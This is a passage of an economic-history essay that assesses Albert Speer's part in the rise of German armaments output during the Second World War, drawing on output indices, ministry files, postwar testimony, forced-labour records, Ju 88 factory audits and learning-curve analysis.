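| German consumption per head (1938 = 100) | 95 | 88 | 82 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| British consumption per head (1938 = 100) | 97 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 88 |
| German war spending, % of GDP | 32 | 49 | 56 | 66 | 71 | – |
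| British war spending, % of GDP | 15 | 43 | 52 | 52 | 55 | 54 |
| German industrial workers on war orders, % | 22 | 50 | 55 | 56 | 61 | – |

By 1941 German consumption had fallen further than British consumption, and Germany was spending a larger share of its income on the war. More than half of its industrial workers were filling war orders. In the first year of the war, the number of men making consumer goods for buyers other than the armed forces fell by 43 per cent. The share of industrial workers on war orders rose by 28 percentage points in 1940 and by only 11 over the next three years, so the biggest shift of workers into war production came before Speer took office.

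These figures rule out a comfortable civilian economy, but they don't prove that Germany was building as many weapons as it could, because war spending includes soldiers' pay and barracks, and war orders include uniforms. Milward could still have been right that Hitler hoped for short wars, but he could not explain why so much spending and so many workers had produced so few additional weapons.

### Inefficiency or investment?

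Overy argues that a badly run system wasted much of what it received. He points to the aircraft industry, where the workforce grew by 50 per cent in the early war years while the output of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent. Output per worker therefore fell by 23 per cent, close to the fall for munitions as a whole. On this view, Speer's achievement was to remove waste that his predecessors had tolerated.

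But falling output per worker does not necessarily mean waste. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who make 100 engines a month. It hires another 1,000, who work half as fast while they learn. Output rises to 150, but output per worker falls by a quarter, about the same as the fall in the German figures for 1939–41. Once the new workers have learned the job, output rises to 200 with no more hiring, which might well look like a miracle to someone who saw only that second rise.

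Scherner and Streb (2006), in *Das Ende eines Mythos?*, explain the German figures in much the same way. They revised the data for armaments as a whole, not only aircraft, and still found that productivity fell from 1939 to 1941 and then rose. They attribute the fall to start-up problems in old and new firms whose workforce and equipment were growing extremely fast, and the recovery mainly to learning on the job.

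This explanation requires heavy investment before Speer, for which historians long lacked reliable figures. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, built a new series for industrial investment from neglected sources. This series shows a "spectacular investment boom" starting in 1936–37, mainly to widen the industrial base for war. Scherner (2012), in *‘Armament in depth’ or ‘armament in breadth’?*, tested the Survey's old distinction. Between 1937 and 1939, German weapons purchases stagnated while investment in the munitions industries grew considerably, the opposite of what would be expected from a government arming only in breadth.

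Scherner's results are strong evidence against the theory of a deliberately limited war economy, and most scholars now reject the idea that Germany followed a planned Blitzkrieg strategy in 1939. The results weaken Overy's argument less, because a government can invest heavily and still invest badly. Milward gives the example of the Hermann Göring Works, a huge state enterprise set up to make steel from poor domestic ore. Walter Rohland, a steel executive who worked for Speer's ministry, told Allied interrogators after the war that Germany could have made more and better steel if the works had never existed. Rohland was not a neutral witness, since he came from the rival private steel industry, but Milward thought he was right.

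Officials at the time counted many weapons purchases as investment. Once Scherner removed them, total German investment in the late 1930s was not unusually high, but a notably large share of it went into preparing industry for war.

Tooze goes further than Scherner and Streb and regards the early fall in productivity as largely a statistical illusion. Instead of Wagenführ's output figures, he prefers production indices that the Bombing Survey published but later historians mostly ignored. Ristuccia and Tooze use these indices for the war years in *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016), a comparison of German and American industry. But they take their wartime labour figures from Wagenführ's tables, and because productivity is output divided by labour, any error in those figures would distort it.

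Evidence from aircraft firms gives some support to the sceptics. In the firms that Budraß and colleagues examined, productivity rose mostly before 1942, when the aggregate series falls. Since aircraft were about 40 per cent of armaments output, even steady productivity there from 1939 to 1941 would have required a fall of about 40 per cent in everything else to bring the average down to 75.9. This is only a rough check, because the proper weights would be shares of the workforce, but so large a fall is hard to believe. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, likewise conclude that aircraft output and productivity grew much more continuously than Wagenführ's index suggests. But Overy's aircraft figures suggest the opposite, perhaps because they cover the whole industry, including new plants that were not yet producing much.

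In 2016, ten years after their first study, Scherner and Streb revised their findings and limited the slump to 1941. Output and productivity fell within Germany that year, but otherwise expanded continuously. They suggest that both fell because firms were moving work to outside suppliers and installing more machinery per worker, changes that disrupt production at first but improve it later.

The finding that domestic output fell in 1941 seems to conflict with the weapon counts, which show German production of tanks, guns and combat aircraft all rising that year. The drop must therefore have been in goods that those counts omit. Ammunition is the most likely candidate, since the army had used less of it than expected in the campaigns of 1940 and could cut its orders. If so, part of the 1941 slump came from a change in what the army ordered, not from inefficiency or the strain of expansion.

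Scherner found that the compulsory exchange of know-how under Speer did not raise productivity in the manufacture of explosive powder, a much simpler product than aircraft. Workers there became more productive as they gained experience and as the plants installed more equipment. But Speer's measures may have done more in tank or gun factories, where there were more separate tasks to reorganize.

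## Ministry papers and testimony: what Speer changed

Historians use the ministry's files and its officials' postwar testimony to work out who changed what inside German industry, which output figures cannot show. On this evidence, Todt and Milch deserve much of the credit that Speer later received. The evidence also shows how far the ramp depended on forced labour. However, nearly all the witnesses had a reputation to protect, and some feared a death sentence.

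### The papers and the witnesses

The fullest series of papers records Speer's conferences with Hitler, from 19 February 1942 almost to the end of the war. Speer, and later Saur, wrote down Hitler's decisions at the time, but Speer had good reason to overstate his own powers. In March 1942, for example, he noted that Hitler had authorized him to reject the general staff's changes to its orders.

Speer's speeches are weaker evidence. In August 1944 he spoke at Posen to the Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional leaders. According to *The Wages of Destruction*, he added the output expected in the first week of August to the July total. This was some weeks before the padding that Tooze described to Rees. The monthly index probably doesn't include the extra week, because if it did, true output in July would have been well below both June's and August's.

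Allied officers questioned Speer and his colleagues in 1945. Speer told them that Hitler had appointed him within hours of Todt's death, over his protests that he knew nothing about armaments. Milward, who drew heavily on these interrogations for *Fritz Todt* and other chapters of his 1966 book, considers this account misleading because Speer had already been responsible for doubling the factory space for building aircraft. Milward adds that it would be inhuman to hold such distortions against a man fighting for his life.

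Speer's colleagues had interests of their own. Saur was describing programmes he had run, and Milch stood trial at Nuremberg for his treatment of foreign workers. Hans Kehrl left an account of how muddled economic management was in 1940, before he joined Speer and became the ministry's chief of planning. The account is in GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history. According to GHDI, a court sentenced Kehrl to several years in prison in 1949. Testimony is most useful where it went against the speaker's own side. Rohland was one of Speer's strongest supporters in heavy industry, yet he told his interrogators that the decision to create a kind of war ministry had come shortly before Todt's death, and that Todt was to lead it.

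Speer left Spandau prison on 1 October 1966. His memoirs (1969) and prison diaries (1975) were huge successes. In *Rechtfertigung und Entlastung*, a study of how Germans saw Speer, Trommer writes that he became a witness for the defence of West Germany as a whole. Budraß and colleagues count the memoirs among the main foundations of the favourable view of his ministry.

### What Todt had begun

On 3 December 1941, two months before Speer took office, Hitler signed an order to rationalize arms production. It called for simpler equipment, modern mass production, a limited number of new factories, and the concentration of orders in the plants with the best methods. Todt was already using committees to control production, and by 22 December he had set them up for general army equipment. He had also begun to replace cost-plus contracts, under which the state repaid a firm's costs plus a percentage,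 with fixed prices.

A second order, "Armament 1942", followed on 10 January and required many more heavy anti-tank guns and more ammunition of almost every calibre. Later that month Todt gave Hitler a plan for strong central control of the war economy. He chaired the first meeting of all the committee chairmen on 6 February and died two days later. Todt had drafted the first circular that Speer sent to the Gauleiter as minister.

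Zilbert (1967), in *The Development of Hauptausschusse und Ringe in the German War Economy*, found that very similar committees had existed in the Weimar Republic, so Todt did not invent them either. The firms building the Ju 88 bomber had been exchanging technical knowledge since before the war, and Budraß and colleagues see some evidence that Speer's reforms drew on their experience.

The armaments index rose by 55 per cent between February and July 1942. Milward credits Todt's reforms, because the rise came too soon for Speer to have caused it. Even the Bombing Survey thought the rise must have come largely from earlier planning or a changed attitude to the war. But two or three months is also very little time for Todt's reforms to have worked.

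The separate figures for each type of weapon suggest that a good part of the first jump came from ammunition factories returning to their 1940 level after Hitler ordered more shells. This recovery did not require a new minister or a new system. Taking January–February 1942 as 100, ammunition output reached 177 in July, while tank output reached only 122. Ammunition had already stood at 178 in July 1940, before falling to around 100 for most of 1941.

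### Committees, rings and the Central Planning Board

Speer extended Todt's system to much more of the economy. Each main committee was responsible for a class of finished weapon, such as tanks or ships. The industrialists who ran these committees decided which plants should make what and passed the best firms' methods on to the others. Speer called this the self-responsibility of industry.

Components were harder to control because most came from small factories scattered across the country, which Todt's committees could hardly reach. Main rings managed parts used in many different weapons, such as ball bearings, while the committees managed finished weapons. *Das „Ministerium Speer“*, a chart from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), shows the whole organization in May 1944, with the committees and rings below about a dozen ministerial offices.

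In March 1942 Speer got Hitler to agree to a main committee for shipbuilding and the navy to agree to one for submarines. He also brought anti-aircraft guns and bombs into the committee system over Göring's objections. Only Speer could appoint the chairmen, and any chairman over 55 had to have a deputy under 40. By January 1944 the committees had spread well beyond weapons. The Timaru Herald's *Germany’s War Industry* (1944), a press report, describes a new committee for the building industry and older business federations that were losing all practical importance.

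In March 1942 the armed forces' economic office, under General Georg Thomas, warned Speer against the policy of concentrating orders in the best plants. It argued that small, scattered firms were easier to keep going when labour was short and would be safer from air raids. The office was losing its powers to Speer, so it had its own reason to object, but Milward thinks the bombing proved it right about the raids.

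Factories needed steel to fill the committees' orders. On 4 April 1942 Hitler agreed to a Central Planning Board, which allocated raw materials to the whole economy. Its three members were Speer, Milch and Paul Körner, Göring's deputy in the Four-Year Plan, and nobody could appeal against its decisions. According to Wagenführ, the steel allotted to the armed forces and the Four-Year Plan rose from 12.6 million tons in 1941 to 16.4 million in 1943, or from 44 to 53 per cent of all steel allocated. Over the same period the armaments index more than doubled, so extra steel explains only part of the growth in output, some of which was in aircraft and needed little steel.

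The Central Planning Board controlled neither labour nor all of the steel supply. Speer's ministry kept steel reserves hidden from both the board and Kehrl, and used them to support tank production. Speer had wanted Karl Hanke, the Gauleiter of Lower Silesia, to run the labour supply, because Gauleiter had been stopping workers from leaving their regions. In March 1942 Hitler instead chose Fritz Sauckel, the Gauleiter of Thuringia, who acted independently for much of the war.

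Speer also did not gain full control of what industry made. In October 1943, twenty months after taking office, he complained to the Gauleiter that Germany was still producing 120,000 typewriters and 200,000 radios a year. The armed forces alone were taking 512,000 pairs of riding boots and 4.4 million pairs of scissors. He wanted support for cuts and no doubt chose the most absurd examples.

### The tank programme of 1942–43

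Between the summer of 1942 and the spring of 1943, tanks had first claim on resources under the slogan "Adolf Hitler Panzer Programme". The results took some time to appear. The tank index stood at 122 in July 1942 and 146 in November, jumped to 199 in December and fell back to 154 in January 1943. It then rose to 465 in May. The table compares tanks with other parts of the armaments index:

| Month | All armaments | Tanks | Aircraft | Motor vehicles |
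|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1943 | 216 | 210 | 205 | 168 |
| May 1943 | 232 | 465 | 211 | 144 |
| December 1943 | 222 | 415 | 186 | 116 |
| February 1944 | 231 | 460 | 186 | 122 |
| July 1944 | 322 | 589 | 367 | 117 |
| December 1944 | 263 | 598 | 224 | 65 |

(The total for July 1944 is 322 in this version of the index, which Milward prints, and 330 in Tooze's book.)

Under the programme, tank output more than doubled in two months, but total armaments output rose by only 7 per cent. Aircraft output was almost flat, and motor vehicle output fell by a seventh. In June tank output dropped back to 340. That drop, like the one after December, suggests that factories had rushed to meet a deadline and then had fewer half-finished tanks left to complete.

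The index also rose faster than the number of tanks. Between 1942 and 1944 its yearly average for tanks increased about fourfold, while Harrison's count of tanks and self-propelled guns tripled. Part of the gap comes from Czech factories, which Harrison leaves out. Much of the rest probably reflects heavier, more expensive models such as the Tiger, which went into development in 1942 largely at Hitler's insistence.

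Total armaments output stayed roughly level for seven months after May 1943. *Qualitative Überlegenheit*, a later chapter of Milward's book, divides the ramp into three rises: February to July 1942, October 1942 to May 1943, and December 1943 to July 1944. Tank production held up well under bombing during the seven level months because of the secret steel, according to the ministry's confidential diary.

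### Fighters under the Jägerstab

Aircraft output more than doubled between early 1942 and the autumn of 1943, while Milch's air ministry was in charge. Milward argues that Speer already controlled the aircraft industry in practice, because the committee system extended to it. Events in late 1943 make his argument hard to accept.

That autumn, after British bombers had devastated Hamburg, Milch's staff drafted a plan to build 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944, two-thirds of them fighters. Speer and Saur did not help to carry it out, and any control Speer had over aircraft production at this point was holding output back. Saur's experts declared the targets unachievable, and Speer attacked William Werner, the air ministry's engine production expert, whom he had put in charge of all motor production earlier that year.

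From 20 to 25 February 1944, American bombers attacked all the main German aircraft factories. Engineering and Science Monthly, a magazine of the California Institute of Technology, reports that German managers expected to lose half their planned output for about two and a half months. Milch then offered to share control with Speer's ministry, and they set up the Jägerstab, or fighter staff. Speer headed it in name, but he had collapsed from overwork and did not return to daily business in Berlin until May. Milch remained effectively in control until the summer, with help from Saur and the SS general Hans Kammler. The air ministry's factories did not formally come under Speer until 1 August.

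The Jägerstab had first claim on all resources. It imposed a 72-hour week across the industry and rewarded favoured workers with food, cigarettes, warm socks and vitamin pills. Milch and Saur toured the factories in a special train and punished managers on the spot. At Regensburg they court-martialled two German contractors who had asked for decent housing for their German workers before rebuilding the Messerschmitt plant. Production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 per cent in March. In September factories delivered 3,538 aircraft, almost 2,900 of them fighters.

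Saur told the Bombing Survey that the Jägerstab had brought about a "total revolution" in a pampered industry. Air ministry officials, puzzled by the production records, had looked into them in the summer of 1944 and reached a different conclusion. Even the simplest fighter took six months to build from raw material, so the Jägerstab's changes could not have their full effect before August, yet aircraft output measured by weight peaked in July. In 1943 the air ministry had also obtained 560,000 additional workers and begun to expand engine production, without which there could have been no surge. After the takeover, Saur adopted almost the same programme he had called unachievable.

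The air ministry wanted the credit for itself, and its argument does not explain everything. Longer hours and quick repairs can finish aircraft already on the line, which must be how output rose in March. Saur was also partly right about the targets, since even in September the industry built only two-thirds of the aircraft Milch had planned for July. The Jägerstab seems to have got the most out of investments others had made, sooner than they could have. Speer himself told journalists in June 1944 that the quick recovery had come from moving capacity out of the tank industry.

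### Forced labour

By Tooze's count, one in three German armaments workers was a foreigner by 1944. Many were prisoners of war or civilians whom the Germans had taken by force. If the whole workforce had grown by 30 per cent since January 1942, as Wagenführ estimated, the number of German workers was equal to only 87 per cent of the January 1942 total. The two figures may rest on slightly different definitions of an armaments worker, but without foreign labour the workforce would almost certainly have shrunk while the army was calling up more men.

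Germany's armaments industry gained more from the workers it took from occupied countries than from the factories there. Tooze calculates that in 1943 deliveries of military equipment from France, Belgium, the Netherlands, occupied Poland, Denmark, Norway and Serbia made up only 9.3 per cent of total armaments production.

The forced workers were far more productive than Nazi propaganda suggested. An air ministry document rated Russian women and skilled Czech workers at 90 to 100 per cent of German performance, French and Belgian workers at 80 to 95 per cent, and Russians in general at 60 to 80 per cent. These are a government office's estimates for people working under duress and often hungry, so they are poor evidence of ability, but they help explain why managers kept asking for more forced workers.

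In the summer of 1942, Heinkel decided to run more than one shift at its aircraft plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin, and took the extra workers from the nearby concentration camp. Camp prisoners made up 11 per cent of the plant's manual workers in September 1942, 35 per cent in March 1943 and 53 per cent in March 1944. Budraß and colleagues call this exceptional. At Junkers, camp prisoners and prisoners of war together were only about 2 per cent of employees in September 1943, although foreign civilians were more than a third.

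The use of camp labour grew quickly under the Jägerstab. In March 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Milch that 36,000 camp prisoners were working in the aircraft industry and that he hoped to raise the number to 90,000. That summer an estimated 35 per cent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory came from SS subcontractors. Prisoners at the Flossenbürg camp made engine cowlings and radiator covers for the factory's fighters, and prisoners at Mauthausen made parts of the fuselage. At least 20,000 people died in Flossenbürg and its subcamps.

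At Mittelbau-Dora, in the Harz mountains, prisoners dug tunnels and then built V-2 rockets in them. Historians usually estimate that about 20,000 of some 60,000 prisoners died there. Each rocket cost 250,000 marks, and Milward estimates that the same effort could have produced at least six high-performance fighters. Speer's ministry nevertheless celebrated the project as another of its miracles. Milch wanted similar discipline in the aircraft factories. In March 1944 he told air force engineers that not every subordinate could say "For me, the law no longer exists", and promised to cover for those who broke it.

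Germany occupied Hungary that same month, and the Jägerstab began to count on the labour of Hungarian Jews. On 26 May 1944 Speer attended its meeting for the first time since his illness. An official in touch with Auschwitz reported that the first transports had offered the ministry only "children, women, and old men with whom very little can be done". The SS murdered most of those it judged unfit for work. A month later the Jägerstab heard that 13,000 Jewish women would be available in batches of 500, so that smaller firms could employ them too. These minutes are hard to reconcile with Speer's postwar portrayal of himself as an unpolitical manager.

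### How much was Speer's doing

In 1946 Kaldor praised Speer's administration as the German war economy's one great success, and the files give this view some support. Milward, writing twenty years later, gives three reasons for the rise in output. The economy had considerable slack, Speer was an exceptionally able minister, and, most important, he completed the central control that Todt had begun. Before 1942 the armed forces could change their orders at will and compete for the same steel, but afterwards there was usually one office that could refuse them.

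Tooze accepts that the weapons were real, but he does not think producing them took special genius. He told Rees that any modern industrial economy will produce more if it has a single target and ruthless priorities, and that Speer moved resources from one showpiece programme to the next. Each record then became a newsreel story. In Tooze's view, the result was no more impressive than what Britain achieved and far less impressive than the Soviet ramp.

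The monthly figures support Tooze best for the spring of 1943, when tank output surged and little else grew, and less well for 1944. Between February and July 1944, aircraft output doubled, tank output rose by 28 per cent and total output by 39 per cent. Moving resources around can't explain a rise in almost everything at once, even if motor vehicle output stagnated. Much of the increase came from workers and engine plants that Milch had secured in 1943, from longer hours, and from prisoners whom the Jägerstab could use without regard for their lives.

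Speer's own contribution in 1944 was to give aircraft the priority and the secret steel that he had kept for tanks. This mattered a great deal, but he could have done it months earlier. He did it only once Milch had agreed to share control, after aircraft output had fallen over the winter.

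## Factory audits: how the Ju 88 bomber became cheaper to build

The best evidence of what went on inside German aircraft factories is the audit reports on six firms and the files of a seventh, Henschel. Ministry files record who gave orders but contain little about the work itself. Budraß and colleagues used the factory records to argue that the decisions behind the rise in aircraft output date from 1937 and 1938, and that most of the gain in efficiency came before Speer took office. The records support the first claim well, but whether they support the second depends on how one measures efficiency.

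### One bomber, many firms

In May 1938 the air ministry chose the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber designed by Junkers, as one of the air force's main weapons. Göring then set up a programme to build it in large numbers. The firms chosen for the programme had to stop making their existing aircraft and convert their plants. Junkers acted almost as a state agency, distributing raw materials and workers among the other firms and deciding what each should make. It also gave them its designs and technical help. Several of the firms at first strongly resisted taking orders from a competitor.

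The 1939 plan divided the work among five groups of factories, with a combined peak of 300 aircraft a month. Junkers was to build only 65. In one group, due to build 80 a month, Henschel made fuselages and engine mountings, Arado made wings, and an AEG plant made tail units. Henschel and Arado then each assembled complete aircraft from the parts. Wings and fuselages took more than half of the hours needed to build a multi-engine military aircraft, so letting a firm concentrate on one or the other mattered a good deal. A firm that makes the wings for all 80 aircraft a month gains experience with wings twice as fast as one that builds 40 complete aircraft.

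Weser, a firm in Bremen, took over production of the older Ju 87 dive bomber so that Junkers could concentrate on the Ju 88. The firms in the original plan employed more than half of all German airframe workers. By September 1944, when the programme ended, they had built about 14,000 Ju 88s.

### Hours, costs and value

In October 1939 a Ju 88 took 100,000 working hours to build. By August 1941 the average at Junkers, ATG and Siebel was 15,317. ATG and Siebel did not start until January 1940, so the first figure must be for Junkers alone. The two newcomers raised the average for a few months in the spring of 1940. At the end of its 1942/43 accounting year, Junkers needed about 7,000 hours per aircraft.

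Henschel's files show a similar fall. The firm needed more than 700 hours to produce 1,000 marks' worth of output when it began, and 29 hours in December 1943. Its biggest improvement also came in the first year.

The auditors' figures for Junkers show where the money went. The table compares the dearest batch of one version of the Ju 88 in 1940/41 with the cheapest batch of another in 1942/43:

| Marks per aircraft | 1940/41 | 1942/43 | Saving |
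|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14,998 | 5,750 | 9,248 |
| Materials | 141,996 | 101,500 | 40,496 |
| Other costs | 39,831 | 23,895 | 15,936 |
| Total | 196,825 | 131,145 | 65,680 |

The total cost fell by a third. Comparing the most expensive and cheapest batches slightly exaggerates the fall, and the versions differ, but the cost of the A-4 version fell by just as much between those years. Labour costs fell fastest, by about 60 per cent, but this accounted for only 14 per cent of the total saving because Junkers had spent so little on its own labour. Most of the saving came from materials. Budraß and colleagues point out that experienced workers waste less metal, and that suppliers' costs also fall with experience, so they can charge less for their parts.

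To compare whole firms, they calculated value added per worker, which is the value of a firm's output minus its spending on materials and parts, divided by its number of manual workers. Across the seven firms, it grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941, but by only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. They argue that output grew after 1941 mainly because the firms had more workers and equipment and used their plants more fully.

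After 1941 the firms' workforces grew by about 10 per cent a year on average and their fixed assets by about 8 per cent. The official balance sheets understate this investment, because the state let firms write off new equipment quickly to hide profits and because leased plants did not appear in the accounts. The study corrects for both where the records allow. But more equipment does not explain why productivity grew faster at some firms than at others. ATG had the least capital per worker and still improved steadily, while Arado's capital per worker grew quickly and its productivity did not.

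The study is not cautious enough about the low growth rates for 1942 and 1943, because value added was measured in current prices while aircraft prices were falling. Between 1940/41 and 1942/43, Junkers' cost per aircraft, excluding materials, fell by 46 per cent. If value added per aircraft fell by a similar amount, a worker producing the same value added was building almost twice as many aircraft. Hours per aircraft halved after August 1941, which fits this reading.

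Harrison's weapon counts also suggest that the value figures miss much of the growth in output. German output of combat aircraft rose 2.3-fold between 1941 and 1943, but value added at the seven firms rose by only about 30 per cent, judging by the growth in their workforce and in value added per worker. Other firms may have grown faster, and some of the extra aircraft were small fighters, but falling prices probably explain much of the gap. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge that falling prices hide some of the growth, though they think longer working hours partly offset this. At Junkers the working week rose from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 in 1940/41, too little to offset a halving of value per aircraft.

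The labour hours needed to build a Ju 88 fell by 85 per cent in the 22 months to August 1941, then more slowly, by roughly half, over the next two years. The second fall was still large, and most of it came while Speer was in office. He did not necessarily cause it, because hours normally go on falling during a long production run.

### How steep was the learning curve?

The usual formula for the learning curve is

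*h*ₙ = *h*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *h*₁ is the hours needed for the first aircraft, *h*ₙ the hours for the *n*th, and *b* measures how fast the hours fall. Doubling the number built multiplies the hours by 2⁻ᵇ, so the saving per doubling is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Economists often call this relationship Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer who published it in 1936. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, Wright's conjecture concerned a given model of aircraft built in a given plant.

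Richthofen had already collected suitable figures in his thesis of 1929. He measured the hours of work per ton of aircraft:

| Aircraft in the series | Dornier | Junkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11,800 | 21,400 |
| 3rd | 10,200 | 14,100 |
| 12th | 8,200 | 10,300 |
| 50th | – | 3,600 |

For Junkers, *b* is ln(21,400/3,600) ÷ ln 50, or 0.46, which means a saving of 27 per cent per doubling. For Dornier, the same calculation up to the twelfth aircraft gives only 10 per cent. The Junkers saving was about 15 per cent per doubling between the third and twelfth aircraft but 40 per cent between the twelfth and fiftieth, so a single rate describes these short series badly.

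The published Ju 88 data are not enough for a proper estimate of how much labour hours fell with each doubling of cumulative output. They give hours by month, without the number of aircraft each firm had built by then, and they average three firms that were at different stages and made different parts. They only allow one to assume a rate and calculate how much cumulative output would have had to grow. Hours fell by a factor of 6.5 up to August 1941. If they fell by 27 per cent with each doubling, the cumulative number built would have had to rise about 60-fold over the same period, or about 340-fold if they fell by 20 per cent.

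The planners had expected the fall and designed the programme to exploit it. They predicted that the thousandth Ju 88 would take 25,000 hours to build, whereas Junkers' previous bomber had never taken fewer than 30,000.

Better data exist for the American B-17, a four-engined heavy bomber that Boeing built in Seattle. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that hours per airframe fell from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The near match with the Ju 88's 15,317 is a coincidence, since the B-17 was a much larger aircraft. Under the usual formula, hours fall by 27.9 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, which fits the data well until production slows. By December 1944 Boeing was delivering only 100 aircraft a month and hours had risen to 21,357, although the formula predicted a further fall because cumulative output was still growing.

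Mishina obtained a better fit by using current monthly output and the plant's highest monthly output to date. Once he included these, cumulative output explained nothing more. He concludes that the plant learned when it had to reach a new level of output, and learned little from repeating what it could already do. The evidence for this depends heavily on the last few months, when Boeing was converting the plant to another bomber and some confusion was likely. Still, it points to a weakness in the Ju 88 figures, because monthly and cumulative output both rose strongly from 1939 to 1941. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the fall in hours came from experience and how much from working on a larger scale.

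Simple learning curves can also reverse cause and effect. In wartime the government sends orders to the plants it expects to deliver, so a plant may have built many aircraft because it was already improving fast. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in data on 61 American aircraft plants. To avoid the problem, he looked at changes in each plant's output that came from national demand for a whole class of aircraft, such as bombers, because that demand depended on military strategy. When demand rose by 1 per cent, an average plant's productivity rose by about a third of 1 per cent. The effect was considerably stronger in plants that were already using their machines and workers intensively.

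Nobody has run such a test on the German firms. The American results make it likely that these firms really did learn, especially since labour was so short, but the results also suggest that part of any simple German learning curve could reflect the air ministry's choice of firms.

### Who learned?

The simplest explanation of a learning curve is that workers get faster as they repeat a job, which requires them to stay in it. Departures from Junkers equalled 19 per cent of its year-end workforce in 1939 and 37 per cent in 1942. New recruits made up about 40 per cent of the workforce each year, and many were poorly suited to the work. ATG told its auditor that Germans whom the state had forced out of their old trades needed long training, and Arado dismissed 1,100 workers in 1942 for lack of aptitude. Budraß and colleagues suspect that some of these workers were pretending to be incompetent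 so that they could go home.

They therefore attribute most of the learning to managers and production methods. The auditor of Junkers attributed the labour savings of 1941/42 mainly to technical rationalization, better methods and new assembly lines. At Siebel, the average number of workers needed for the final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 in 1941 to 2.2 in 1943. The auditor again gave assembly lines as the reason and thought interchangeable parts might have helped.

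Boeing had the same experience. Its direct workforce reached 21,083 in February 1942 and then fell to about 17,000, while experienced men left for the army or became supervisors. The number of women employed rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 in early 1944, and few of them had been there more than a year or two when the plant reached its peak. Most of the machinery was in place by mid-1942, yet the factory, which was equipped to build 75 bombers a month, built 362 in March 1944.

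Mishina attributes this to how quickly aircraft moved through the plant. The number of unfinished aircraft in a plant equals monthly output multiplied by the months each one spends there. Floor space limits that number, so output can grow only if aircraft pass through faster. The average time fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944, which allowed about three times the output in the same space. Managers had divided the airframe into smaller sections so that more people could work on it at once. They also improved templates and instructions so that parts fitted without rework, and made sure parts arrived when assemblers needed them. This took a large office staff, and the department for planning and controlling production grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though some of them were by then working on another bomber.

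German managers also tried to use suggestion schemes to collect what workers had learned before they left. About 1,000 German companies had such schemes in 1940, and about 35,000 had them by the end of 1943. The German Labour Front, the Nazi organization for workers, printed suggestion forms in a dozen languages, and Heinkel asked even its concentration camp prisoners for ideas. Karl Frydag, who had headed the committee for aircraft production under Speer, named these schemes among the causes of the production miracle when Allied investigators questioned him in August 1945.

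High turnover does not rule out learning by workers. A firm can lose a third of its people every year and still keep a core of foremen and skilled men, and the German figures do not separate long-serving employees from people who left after a few weeks. Even so, the evidence for learning by managers is good, because the largest savings the auditors explained came from changes an individual worker could not have made. Learning by managers also helps explain how aircraft firms could keep improving while the army took their experienced workers.

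### What a change of product cost

A better layout or a set of templates is useful only as long as the factory keeps making much the same thing. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964), changing an existing model causes a brief bump in the learning curve, which engineers called a scallop, and hours then quickly return to their old path. Introducing a new model essentially restarts the curve.

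When the Ju 88 firms changed to the A-4 version in the spring of 1941, hours per aircraft rose for a few months but were back on trend by June. Heinkel's factory at Oranienburg had to make much larger changes. It had been building a complete bomber, the He 111, when the air ministry told it in 1940 to make Ju 88 wings instead. In 1942 it had to switch from the wings to a new heavy bomber, the He 177. In 1944 it was ordered to drop the He 177 and assemble Fw 190 fighters.

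In 1940 Heinkel had the highest value added per worker of the seven firms, but by 1942 it had fallen behind Junkers, Henschel, Arado, Weser and Siebel. It had to replace so much machinery for the He 177 that its fixed assets lost 28 per cent of their value in 1942/43 through ordinary depreciation alone.

*Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German "armament miracle"?* (Scherner and Streb, 2004), an early draft of the audit study, puts the loss of productivity after the change to the He 177 at about 25 per cent. But the draft's own figures for sales and workers show a larger fall with the earlier change from whole aircraft to wings. Sales per worker fell by about 27 per cent between 1940 and 1941/42, and by only about 7 per cent in the following year. Part of the first fall may reflect the lower value of wings. The change to the He 177 also coincided with the arrival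 of thousands of camp prisoners, so it was not the only disruption. The records show that productivity fell at Heinkel while it rose at firms with steady work, but they do not isolate the effect of any one switch.

Henschel's case is clearer because so little else changed. In mid-1943 the air ministry ordered the firm to prepare to build the Me 410, a heavy fighter designed by Messerschmitt. Henschel had almost finished converting its plant when the ministry withdrew the order and told it to go back to the Ju 88. Later in 1944 the ministry cancelled the Ju 88 too. Henschel, one of the most efficient German aircraft firms, had spent months preparing for an aircraft it never built in series, and its productivity fell in 1944, when Germany urgently needed more aircraft.

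### Contracts and the reward for cutting costs

If managers did most of the learning, their incentives matter. Cost-plus contracts gave them a reason not to cut costs, because the firm's profit was a percentage of its costs. With a premium of 5 per cent, a firm that builds an aircraft for 200,000 marks earns 10,000 marks. If it cuts the cost to 150,000, it earns only 7,500. Under a fixed price of 210,000 marks, the same saving would raise its profit from 10,000 to 60,000.

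In late 1936, procurement officials complained that aircraft firms were raising their labour costs to increase their profits. Outsiders could not tell necessary costs from padding, so in the spring of 1937 the air ministry changed to fixed prices for aircraft built in series. It based the price of each batch on the costs of earlier ones and the further learning it expected from the firm. Firms could keep what they saved as long as their profit stayed below a ceiling, at first 10 per cent of sales. In the example, the firm could therefore keep 21,000 marks of the 60,000.

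Managers benefited personally from these profits, even in state-owned firms. At Junkers, profit-sharing bonuses made up 20 to 50 per cent of a board member's pay.

The ministry's estimates usually lagged behind the firms' progress in cutting costs. In 1942 it assumed that Siebel had nothing more to learn about making Ju 88 wings, yet Siebel's labour costs fell by about another 25 per cent over the next few batches. The ministry cut the price of the A-4 only three times in two years. Junkers' profit per aircraft dropped after each cut, then generally grew until the next. When the ministry cut the price sharply, Junkers' costs promptly fell to match, so Budraß and colleagues suspect that the firm had held back improvements until the new price took effect.

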